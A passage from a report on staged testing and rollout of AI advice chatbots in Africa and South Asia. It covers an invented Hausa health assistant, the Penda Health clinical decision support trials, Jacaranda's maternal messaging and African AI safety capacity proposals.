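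Practitioners don't all follow the levels in order. Fuletra and You interviewed organisations in health, justice and other fields and found that they began with whatever uncertainty mattered most. For some this was safety, and for others it was whether anyone would use the product. The framework's supporters also disagree about when to measure impact. According to IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact*, Agency Fund co-founder Temina Madon warned that many organisations turn to randomised trials before they understand how people experience the product. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* instead recommends checking the model and product, measuring impact early to get a baseline, and measuring it again once enough has changed.

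An early trial is rarely possible for the harm that matters most to the Hausa team. Suppose 20% of families normally delay care in an emergency and the assistant cuts this to 15%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 900 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 users, the assistant would see about ten emergencies a week, so the trial would take 90 weeks. With 10,000 users, it would take nine weeks. Early on, the team can measure whether users understand the advice, but not whether the assistant saves lives.

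### NIST's framework and guidance for small firms

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (responsibilities and policies), "map" (the context and possible harms), "measure" (testing and tracking), and "manage" (deciding what to do about the results). Governing runs through all the work, and a team repeats the other three as the product changes, so the functions are not sequential stages. A small team can use them as a checklist at each stage of development, but they don't specify how many users to admit or when to stop.

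MeriTalk reported that, soon after the framework's release, speakers at a conference said most larger businesses were already working on it, but a US Chamber of Commerce director said small businesses lacked the resources. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a version for American finance, with a questionnaire that places a firm at a stage of AI adoption, followed by a list of 230 controls. The list is meant to scale down for small institutions, but spending half an hour on each of the 230 controls would take 115 hours, or more than 14 working days.

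NIST's guides for small firms are shorter but deal with other subjects. *Introducing the RMF Small Enterprise Quick Start Guide* (2024) presents seven steps for information security and privacy, with basic tasks for each. It could help the Hausa team protect its records, but it doesn't cover whether the assistant gives good advice.

There is almost no evidence that any of these frameworks reduces harm. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies of responsible AI in industry. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that nine American trade associations urged the government in February 2026 to keep the core of NIST's framework during a revision. They called it a "cornerstone" and said companies had invested heavily in it. This shows that companies use the framework, but not that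 it makes their customers safer. The Center for Global Development explains that the four levels came from observing non-profits in an Agency Fund programme, so they probably fit how such teams work. Nobody appears to have compared teams that follow them with teams that don't.

For a small team building a chatbot, the four levels are the better starting point because they come with concrete minimums. NIST's functions add two missing steps, assigning responsibility for each risk and deciding whether the project should continue at all.

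### The invented assistant, stage by stage

The plan below combines these ideas with the tests and protections described earlier. The numbers are invented, and a staff day is eight hours.

| Stage | Users | Tasks | Staff days | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None | Settle consent, hosting and the advice-only role; rank the harms; try three base models on 100 questions | 15 | One model misses no danger signs, and clinics agree to take referrals | No model passes, or a recorded list of danger signs would do as well |
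| Prototype | 10 paid testers | Write and run 600 prompts; hold a red-teaming day; build topic limits, logs, alerts and the off switch | 30 | A build meets the limits set in advance, and the off switch works | The fourth build still misses emergencies |
| Closed pilot, 4 weeks | 100 | The nurse approves every reply before it goes out; staff phone every user afterwards | 25 | The nurse has corrected no dangerous reply for two weeks, and users understood the advice | Someone comes to serious harm through the advice, or most users can't act on it |
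| Supervised launch, at least 8 weeks | 1,000 | Nurses read every conversation within a day; engineers compare the alerts with what the nurses find | 50 | Four weeks pass without a dangerous answer, and alerts catch at least 80% of emergencies | The same dangerous fault returns after a fix, or unread conversations pile up |
| Wide release | 3,000, then 10,000, then 20,000 | Answer alerts and complaints; read samples; send test emergencies | 3 a week | Four weeks pass at each size with every urgent alert answered on time | Money for the nurse runs out, or a serious incident has no fix |

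The work before wide release takes 120 staff days, about a seventh of a four-person team's working year. If a stop condition is met, the team pauses the service, sends users the clinic list and decides whether to go back a stage or end the project.

The pilot can show how people describe symptoms, who else reads the user's phone and whether the nearest clinic is open, but it is too small to show that the assistant is safe. If each user asks one question a week, the pilot will produce 400 questions, and a system that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 would probably give none. At five messages per question, the nurse would approve 500 replies a week, which takes about eight hours at a minute each. The assistant can therefore answer only while she is on duty, and should send the clinic list at other times.

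The supervised launch provides much stronger evidence. Reading 1,000 conversations a week at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, close to a full-time job, and someone has to cover weekends. A system that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 would have less than a 2% chance of getting through four weeks, or 4,000 questions, without one. A system ten times safer would still fail about a third of the time, and each repeat would take another 17 staff days of reading. The test is worth that time because even a system that passes could give up to 15 dangerous answers a week among 20,000 users.

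This is also the only stage when the team can measure how many emergencies its alerts miss, because the nurses read every conversation. At 3,000 users, reading everything would take 100 hours a week, so the team would have to rely on the alerts without that check.

Other products need different numbers. The Agency Fund (2025) considers red teaming most important for agents, long conversations, high-risk subjects and very large user groups. A farming chatbot that only reports market prices could go through the pilot and supervised launch in a few weeks. The payment agent for the hypothetical farmers' cooperative should only propose payments during its pilot, and a person should make them.

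### When stage gates become paperwork

Stage gates can end in symbolic compliance, where developers fill in a form for each stage without changing the product. One developer Gao and colleagues interviewed pointed to disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

A gate is harder to fake when it depends on an observed result, such as four weeks without a dangerous answer, and when someone outside the engineering team can check it. The Hausa team could keep one page per stage with the conditions, the results and the nurse's signature. It should write the conditions before the stage begins and record any later change and the reason for it. If no gate has ever delayed the product, the gates are too easy unless the product is unusually good.

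This won't stop a team that is determined to launch. In a team of four whose grant is about to end, the nurse may sign because her job depends on the launch. Staff at a clinic that takes the referrals have less to lose if the launch is delayed, so they would be better judges of the last two gates.

### Who bears the risk of a pilot?

Pilots in poorer communities can expose people to an untested system that the developers would not use for their own children. Consent protects people less than usual, because someone with no other source of advice can hardly refuse. The argument for piloting anyway is that these people already go without care, and waiting for proof leaves them without it for longer.

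That argument holds only if people would otherwise get no help. The Center for Global Development's playbook points out that the right comparison may be a simpler chatbot, a human or a paper-based process. The Hausa team could give everyone in the area the recorded danger signs, whether or not they join the pilot. The assistant would then have to be better than the recording, and nobody would have to accept the risk of using it to get basic help.

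Teams can also learn a good deal without exposing anyone to a model's mistakes. According to Fuletra and You, Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a WhatsApp prototype that worked "well enough" straight to users to learn whether they liked it. A team could learn the same thing by having a nurse write the replies. Users should know that a person is answering and that the team is studying how they use the service.

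It is better to include people like a grandmother in a village near Sokoto while the nurse still approves every reply, because that is when the assistant is least able to hurt them. Educated people in Kano with good phones can cope best with a mistake, but the team would learn little about users like her from a pilot limited to them. The team should pay for participants' mobile data, let them leave without losing access to the nurse during the pilot, and tell them beforehand what will happen when it ends.

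### Growth before evidence

Funders often want products to have many users, and a product can gain them long before anyone knows whether it helps. FarmerChat, an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green, serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries while randomised trials are still under way, according to Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on its advice. That is encouraging if the advice is good, but farmers would also act on bad advice.

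The case for growing early is that it could help more people sooner and reveal rare failures. If the Hausa assistant gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, going straight from prototype to 20,000 users would produce about 240 dangerous answers in 12 weeks, compared with about eight under the staged plan. But the assistant would also handle 2,400 emergencies in that time. If one in ten of those families went to a clinic because of the assistant, 240 families would benefit. The harm and the benefit could be about equal, and the team can't know which is larger without evidence. Very rare failures also appear only at scale. A fault that affects one question in 100,000 would show up about once every five weeks at 20,000 users and almost certainly not at all in a pilot.

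Growing in steps can produce the missing evidence. When the assistant reaches 10,000 users, the team could choose by lottery which communities get it first and compare them with those still waiting. The team would need to survey people without the assistant to find emergencies among them, and the comparison would need more people than the simple calculation suggests, because neighbours tend to have similar outcomes. Abrol and colleagues describe how a Brazilian state did something similar with Letrus, a tool that gives students feedback on essays. The state ran a randomised evaluation alongside the pilot and expanded the tool statewide after the students who used it scored higher on national writing tests.

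Abrol and colleagues urge funders to ask for model test results, including rates of unsafe answers, before requiring an impact study. Funders could also remove two bad incentives by paying for each completed stage, including one that ends in a decision to stop. A grant that pays per user rewards the Hausa team for skipping the supervised launch, and one that pays only when the team passes a gate rewards it for lowering the standard for passing.

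## What do documented projects in Africa and South Asia show?

The best-documented project is at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where researchers have studied two versions of an AI tool and tested the second in a randomised trial. The evidence is thinner for Jacaranda Health's messages to Kenyan mothers, Digital Green's advice service for farmers and Lelapa AI's small language model, and much of it comes from the organisations themselves or their funders.

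### Penda's first version

Penda is a social enterprise with 16 clinics and more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda introduced electronic records in 2017 and simple rule-based reminders soon afterwards, long before it used a language model. Within a year of adding the reminders, alongside other work to improve quality, Penda's adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to over 90%.

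In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which gave clinical officers a language model's comments on their notes when they clicked a button. The tool was meant to catch missed diagnoses and wrong treatments. The main safeguard was that the clinician made every decision. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the model's comments in each from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to judge, and the other 99 scored 3 or higher.

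In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an outside panel of trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The system's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but 115 records (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In another 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. These counts don't show whether patients benefited overall, because one dangerous prescription can outweigh several small corrections.

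If 7.8% of the answers had been harmful by the panel's standard, the first audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99 cases, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The two groups of reviewers probably judged differently, since a single overall score can hide one bad line in a good answer. The cases may also have differed. A small team can manage an audit of this size, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a record. It should use outside reviewers and ask them to mark any line that could hurt a patient.

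### The second version and the 2025 study

Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits. Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o through an API and ran in the background whenever a clinician finished part of the notes. It showed a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for advice the clinician could open, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda put Kenyan guidelines, details of its clinics and examples of each colour into the model's instructions rather than fine-tuning it.

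Some faults appeared only when people used the tool. In testing, closing a red alert could trigger another check and another alert, so clinicians soon learned to ignore the alerts. After the launch, staff observing clinicians found that answers arrived too late when many people used the system at once. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. In all, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing who had used the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

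That is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The same figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Even when the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, the doctors found an error in 34% of visits, so a clinician who took the green tick as approval would often have been wrong.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the doctors judged notes and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect, so this is a smaller concern than the longer notes. The tool also seemed to lengthen visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without it to 16.4 minutes with it.

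In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance. Penda had these answers for fewer than four in ten patients.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors, and helped to analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The doctors didn't know which visits involved the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it, but OpenAI still had a say in what the study reported about its own product.

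### A right answer that may not have reached anyone

The most serious documented failure happened early in this rollout. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. At the time, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice. The invented Hausa health assistant has the same weakness when its nurse is offline.

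For the comparison group, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its verdicts without showing them. A young adult in this group died after reporting chest pain, and the tool had raised several red alerts before the death. Shadow mode is a cheap way to try a new version without exposing patients to its mistakes. But a team has to decide beforehand whether someone will read the hidden alerts and act on emergencies, even if that spoils the comparison.

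Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about the group with the tool. Reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer choice. In one of these, a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. Such reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the visit.

### The randomised trial

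A larger group of researchers then tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), published in June 2026, reports a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or dying.

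Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the group without it. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance, so the evidence for it is weak.

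The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the health non-profit that sponsored it, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. All of Penda receives roughly that many visits in four months, and the number is nearly seven times the invented Hausa team's user base.

The documented quality of care did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed only part of it in another 57%. The physicians considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about alerts unjustified.

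This finding weakens a safeguard that many teams rely on, which is giving a clinician the final say. Harmful advice from the first version still ended up in the notes, and clinicians often passed over good advice from the second. Having a trained person decide helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to tell good advice from harmful advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She also said that an alert about a baby's fast heartbeat led her to a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

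The model cost four cents per patient, or about $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, in an analysis that the researchers had not planned. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its authority.

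The trial found no sign of harm but was too small to rule out rare injuries. It also covered only one private urban network, which had regular audits and peer review. Such a network may have less to gain from the tool than a rural clinic, but it is better prepared to catch the tool's mistakes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) uses on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate similar support at two Nigerian clinics. Laboratory tests avoid the problem of judging care by the quality of the written records.

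### Jacaranda Health's messages to mothers

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, began in 2011 as a maternity clinic. According to IDRC, a Canadian public funder, the team planned a one-way messaging service and only learned that women could reply when their questions started arriving, so it had to set up a helpdesk in a hurry. The service, called PROMPTS, now sends advice by text message during pregnancy and after birth. The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health* reports that PROMPTS has reached more than 2.77 million mothers and newborns and that a customised language model helps to answer questions in English and Swahili. According to Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide*, Jacaranda's Swahili model, UlizaLlama, is based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.

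The main danger is that an urgent question gets lost among routine ones. The helpdesk receives over 5,000 messages a day, according to the AI4D programme, which supports the project. The system automatically answers simple questions, such as what to eat during pregnancy, and passes serious ones to trained staff. AWS, Jacaranda's cloud supplier, says a nurse phones the mother when the model flags a message as high priority. AWS also claims that humans take part in all AI-driven tasks, which is hard to reconcile with automatic answers unless staff check them later.

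Jacaranda's director of technology, Jay Patel, told the Rockefeller Foundation that the model identifies a question's type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy. At 5,000 messages a day, it would mislabel 350 to 500. Many of these errors are probably harmless, such as filing a question about food under appointments. But as with a model judge, overall accuracy can hide the most serious errors, in this case urgent messages that the model treats as routine.

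The reported benefits need similar care. AWS cites Jacaranda's figures of a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal visits and 1.85 times as much use of family planning after birth. The Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* notes that the organisation's annual internal study shows larger changes in behaviour than its last randomised trial did. Internal studies can overstate a service's effect, because women who sign up and keep replying may be more likely to attend clinics anyway. The figures also cover the whole service, including reminders and nurses, so they don't measure what the language model added.

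Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* reports that grants pay for the service, that county governments share the cost of running it, and that Google's charity gave $1.4 million for the AI work. Patel put the full cost at about $1 per user for service up to a year after birth. A team with 20,000 users could not expect to run the same service for $20,000, because Jacaranda spreads its software and management costs over millions of people.

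Jacaranda has also planned a pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano and extended its model to Hausa and Yoruba, according to its partner eHealth Africa. The pilot is similar to the invented Hausa assistant in language and size, but it has the support of an established helpdesk. The model's accuracy in Swahili is weak evidence of its accuracy in Hausa. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example of a possible failure from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that missed the meaning would classify a message from a woman who needs immediate care as a routine question.

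In a smaller comparison, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) tested two fine-tuned models from HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, against the original Llama 3.1 8B. Licensed Nigerian physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, which was important because HelpMum employs six of the authors. A small team can copy this design for little money to test whether fine-tuning was worth the effort. The team should include dangerous requests as well as ordinary health questions, since Llama 3.1 8B did badly on safety in the AfriGuard tests.

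### Digital Green and other advice services

Digital Green's FarmerChat uses a language model to answer farmers' questions from vetted farming material. It had reached about 15,000 farmers in four countries when Singh and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper, and it has since reached 1.6 million. The obvious risk is that bad advice ruins a crop, which the farmer may discover only months later.

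*AgroAskAI* (2025) reports that people who wanted to use FarmerChat had to upload their own content or join a registered team, which restricted independent evaluation. The paper presents a rival farming assistant, so this complaint deserves some caution, and FarmerChat's developer may have good reasons to limit access. But until results from FarmerChat's randomised trials are published, the main public evidence is the Kenyan survey of whether users acted on its advice.

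*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five similar products, all at an early stage, in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a study of 800 farmers, the products had a net promoter score of about 60. This is the share of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the share who would not, so it measures satisfaction rather than benefit to farmers. The clinicians who answered Penda's survey gave AI Consult a score of 78, but the later trial found no clear benefit for patients.

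All five products let farmers speak instead of type. The software turns speech into text, translates it, finds an answer and reads it aloud. If each step preserved the meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent, all four steps would preserve the meaning of only 81% of questions. A team therefore has to test the whole chain with recorded voices, because testing the language model alone would miss most of these errors. Collis and colleagues also published sets of farming questions with approved answers, which other small teams can use.

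*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot on menstrual health for Urdu speakers, whose developers used two practices that cost almost nothing. They attached a short reminder of the rules on scope, cultural sensitivity and brevity to every question, and they turned on read receipts so that users knew their messages had arrived. The paper also lists several ways people write the same sentence, including in Urdu script, in Latin letters and in a mix of Urdu and English. A team can use such a list to write test prompts.

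### Lelapa AI's small model

Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained InkubaLM from scratch on isiXhosa, isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The model has 0.4 billion parameters, which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and it could run on many phones. People whose languages the large models handle badly may have no usable tools at all, which is a slower harm than a wrong diagnosis, and InkubaLM addresses it.

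InkubaLM's developers reported in their 2024 paper that it performed comparably to much larger models on several tasks. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) includes an outside test of InkubaLM in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. InkubaLM averaged 32.9% across 16 African languages and 34.0% in Hausa, while guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Both reports can be true, because a small model can match larger ones on a task that none of them does well.

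InkubaLM may still be useful after fine-tuning for a narrow job, such as sorting messages by topic. The test results don't support trusting it with open-ended health questions. Developers who build products on it would also have to do nearly all the safety work themselves.

### What these projects had that a start-up lacks

At Penda, the language model was a small expense, much smaller than paying the people who checked its work. The 2025 study needed about 7,050 ratings, because two doctors read some of the visits. At ten minutes each, that would take one doctor more than seven months of full-time work. Both Penda and Jacaranda added AI to a service that could already catch some mistakes. Penda had over 100 clinical officers, a quality team and, since 2020, a system for reporting patient safety problems. Jacaranda had nurses who could phone a mother.

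Outside funding and technical help were also common. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation paid for Penda's two main studies, Google's charity supported Jacaranda, and Lelapa credited Microsoft with providing the computing power to train InkubaLM. A four-person start-up with no clinic can't reproduce these conditions. Its closest substitute is a partner clinic that takes referrals and lends a nurse to review records.

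The full instructions for Penda's AI Consult are public and free to copy. Outside teams can also request a demonstration version for a one-off $700 and up to $500 a month, so three months could cost $2,200, more than the Hausa team's whole testing budget. The free instructions are better value, especially their examples of what should trigger each colour.

Penda's approach to privacy is harder for other developers to copy. Penda trained clinicians to leave names out of their notes, but its data team still found possible identifying details in about five of every 10,000 notes. Members of the public who write to a chatbot have no such training and will reveal far more.

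### The projects compared

The row on harm is an assessment of each product's main danger, and the results come from the studies and claims described above.

| | Penda: AI Consult | Jacaranda: PROMPTS | Digital Green: FarmerChat | Lelapa AI: InkubaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Clinic chain with its own quality team | Non-profit with a staffed helpdesk | Farm-advice non-profit | Language technology company |
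| Base model | GPT-4o, through an API | Customised Llama | Language model with vetted documents | None; trained from scratch |
| Languages | English notes | English and Swahili, with Hausa and Yoruba added | Several, in India and Africa | Five African languages |
| Main harm | Missed diagnosis or wrong treatment | Urgent message treated as routine | Crop lost through bad advice | Speakers left without usable tools |
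| Safety practices | Clinician decides; alerts by severity; record reviews | Sorting by urgency; nurses phone mothers | Vetted sources; user surveys; trials under way | Mostly left to those who build on it |
| Results | Fewer errors in notes; no clear benefit to patients | More clinic visits, by its own figures | Seven in ten surveyed Kenyan users acted on advice | About as good as guessing on one outside test |
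| Failure or weakness | Harmful advice in 7.8% of reviewed records; unreliable early alerts | 7–10% of messages wrongly sorted, by its own figures | Hard for outsiders to test | Little sign of understanding on that test |
| Who paid | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, for the studies | Donors and Kenyan counties | Donors | The company, with computing from Microsoft |

Three practices recur in the products that give advice. Developers supply local guidance or vetted material instead of relying on the base model alone. People with relevant training check answers or take over serious cases. Teams also change the product after watching how people use it, as Penda did with its alerts.

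A safety practice may be common among documented projects even if it doesn't work. Suppose 100 start-ups all have a nurse check urgent messages, and only the ten that survive publish their results. Every published case would include the practice, but readers wouldn't see that the 90 failures used it too. Projects that close rarely have the money or the motive to write up what went wrong. Several projects may also adopt the same safeguard because a shared donor requires it.

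Even within one project, it is hard to tell which practice improved the results. After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, Penda added coaching, local champions and individual feedback, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for the coaching. But the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda had also fixed the slow software and improved the instructions, while the clinicians had gained a month's experience. Penda could have tested the coaching by giving it to a random half of the clinicians who had the tool. A small team can test an inexpensive change, such as new wording for emergency advice, by showing it to a random half of its users and phoning people in both groups to ask what they understood.

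## Which capacity-building proposals would help small developers most?

Nurses, donors and technical partners supported Penda's and Jacaranda's safety work, but most start-ups lack such support. Researchers, think tanks and governments have proposed institutes, training schemes and shared laboratories that could fill part of the gap. Their value to a small developer depends on how much they would help with its own product, for example by providing test questions in Hausa, a week of an experienced tester's time or money to pay graders. Most of the proposals offer little of this because they are meant mainly for governments.

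### The main proposals

The broadest is the five-point plan that Segun and colleagues set out in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*:

1. Governments base their AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. A new African AI safety institute tests locally developed models, studies risks in the region and develops policy. It also seeks enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models.
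3. Schools, universities and civil society groups teach people about AI and its risks, partly through free online courses.
4. A continent-wide early warning system looks for deepfakes and disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, with test suites for more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union holds a yearly forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states, for at least ten years. The forum publishes an annual report, drafts model regulations and negotiates with foreign technology suppliers on behalf of the whole continent.

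The institute would help small developers most, since testing local models is the first task the plan gives it. The language tests would help less, because their purpose is to check the warning system. Software that spots an inflammatory post in Oromo may still fail to recognise from a mother's message that her baby is sick. Joint negotiation could matter more than the tests, because 55 governments might be able to make a company fix its model's failures in Hausa, which one start-up can't do. The plan has no budget or start date, and it treats companies and non-profits mainly as sources of funding and investment.

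*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings brief (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), proposed a quicker route through the Africa AI Council, an advisory body set up by Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries. The Council would immediately convene a temporary working group of African experts to agree on a regional position and represent it abroad. It would then call for a permanent task force to check that models in use meet safety standards and to supply governments with research. The brief describes no service for developers, so a start-up might see the task force as another inspector.

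In her policy brief for Partnership on AI, Dias recommends five strategies for governments:

- decide which AI risks and qualities need checking, starting with a national risk assessment
- choose suitable methods, such as red teaming or audits
- build capacity through education, computing, skills and funding
- set criteria in laws, guidelines or standards
- cooperate with other countries.

The strategies are options for policymakers and include no funding. But one of Dias's examples would suit small developers well. In 2025 Singapore's regulator and the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testers, across ten industries. Each organisation got the outside help with its own product that a team of four lacks.

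Rwanda made the most recent offer in September 2026. Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva told a meeting at the United Nations that the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing for the region, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press. He argued that countries should not simply trust advanced models made elsewhere, and that most could not assess one and would not be able to for years. The offer is to governments and concerns imported models, but if the agency published its results, small developers could see which base models miss danger signs in Swahili or Hausa before choosing one.

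### Programmes already running

The closest match to the proposed African institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that it opened in late September 2025 with a three-year plan for research, training and policy work. The university's partner is the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and several of his co-authors work. The university says the hub's projects include red-teaming methods for systems trained in Africa and lightweight tools for detecting disinformation. A product team could use the red-teaming methods once they are public. The hub's computing scheme is for researchers, and iAfrica's *UK Backs New AI Projects in Africa* says its training is for students, researchers and policymakers.

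The same iAfrica article describes a programme that does fund tests of real products. The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, run by J-PAL and IDinsight, has £2.75 million for experiments that measure what AI tools achieve in Africa and Asia. Such experiments suit products with many users, but the hypothetical Hausa team first needs to find out whether its assistant gives dangerous answers.

Two smaller organisations mainly train people. The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs fellowships for African researchers in AI governance and technical safety, and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town offers courses and support to people entering the field. Both concentrate on risks from very capable models, which are the risks a small product team can do least about. A start-up is therefore most likely to benefit by hiring a good candidate from one of these programmes.

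The plans for the newest centre give the most detail about businesses. On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, the Kenyan organisation that struggled with data protection law, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. According to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre's proposed laboratory would develop shared assessment methods and benchmarking resources, and the centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly. allAfrica reports that the centre will begin with the standards authority's own internal operations and only later expand into professional training and services for industry. It will offer certification only if it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. These conditions should come first, because a certificate based on an unproven test would mislead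 buyers.

Computing programmes are the easiest for a start-up to use where they exist. India's government rents more than 30,000 shared GPUs to start-ups and researchers for roughly 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. This helps with fine-tuning but makes little difference to the cost of testing, because only $172 of the Hausa team's $1,652 testing budget went on computing. Dias, however, puts the minimum for evaluating medium to large models at four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each, and cites Google Cloud prices of $500 to $64,000 a month. But her source for the hardware is MLPerf Training, which measures how fast computers train models, and querying a finished model takes far less hardware.

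### What has happened since each proposal

Smart Africa set up the Africa AI Council, but without the safety group. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release, lists 15 members and six themes: infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. Safety could fit under governance, which iAfrica's *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy* (2025) describes as covering regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics. Neither account mentions a separate working group or task force on safety.

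The Council has been more active on investment. In March 2026 it proposed an AI Fund for Africa, according to *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* in Tunisie Haut Debit, whose editor sits on the Council. The article lists $500 million to invest in specialised funds, $200 million for co-investment, $200 million for innovation challenges and $100 million for technical assistance. These amounts total $1 billion, although the headline gives $2.5 billion, and none of them is for safety. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a larger target of up to $10 billion by 2035. allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) lists five areas to strengthen (data, computing, skills, trust and capital) but gives no amount for trust.

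Rwanda's cabinet approved its AI agency in June 2026, three months before the prime minister's offer. Nkurunziza (2026), in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*, noted that the government had not yet published the agency's structure or timetable. iAfrica's *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (2026) found no budget or timeline for the agency in Nsengiyumva's September speech. He named affordable computing and energy as Rwanda's biggest constraints. A laboratory needs both, so outside teams should not plan around it yet.

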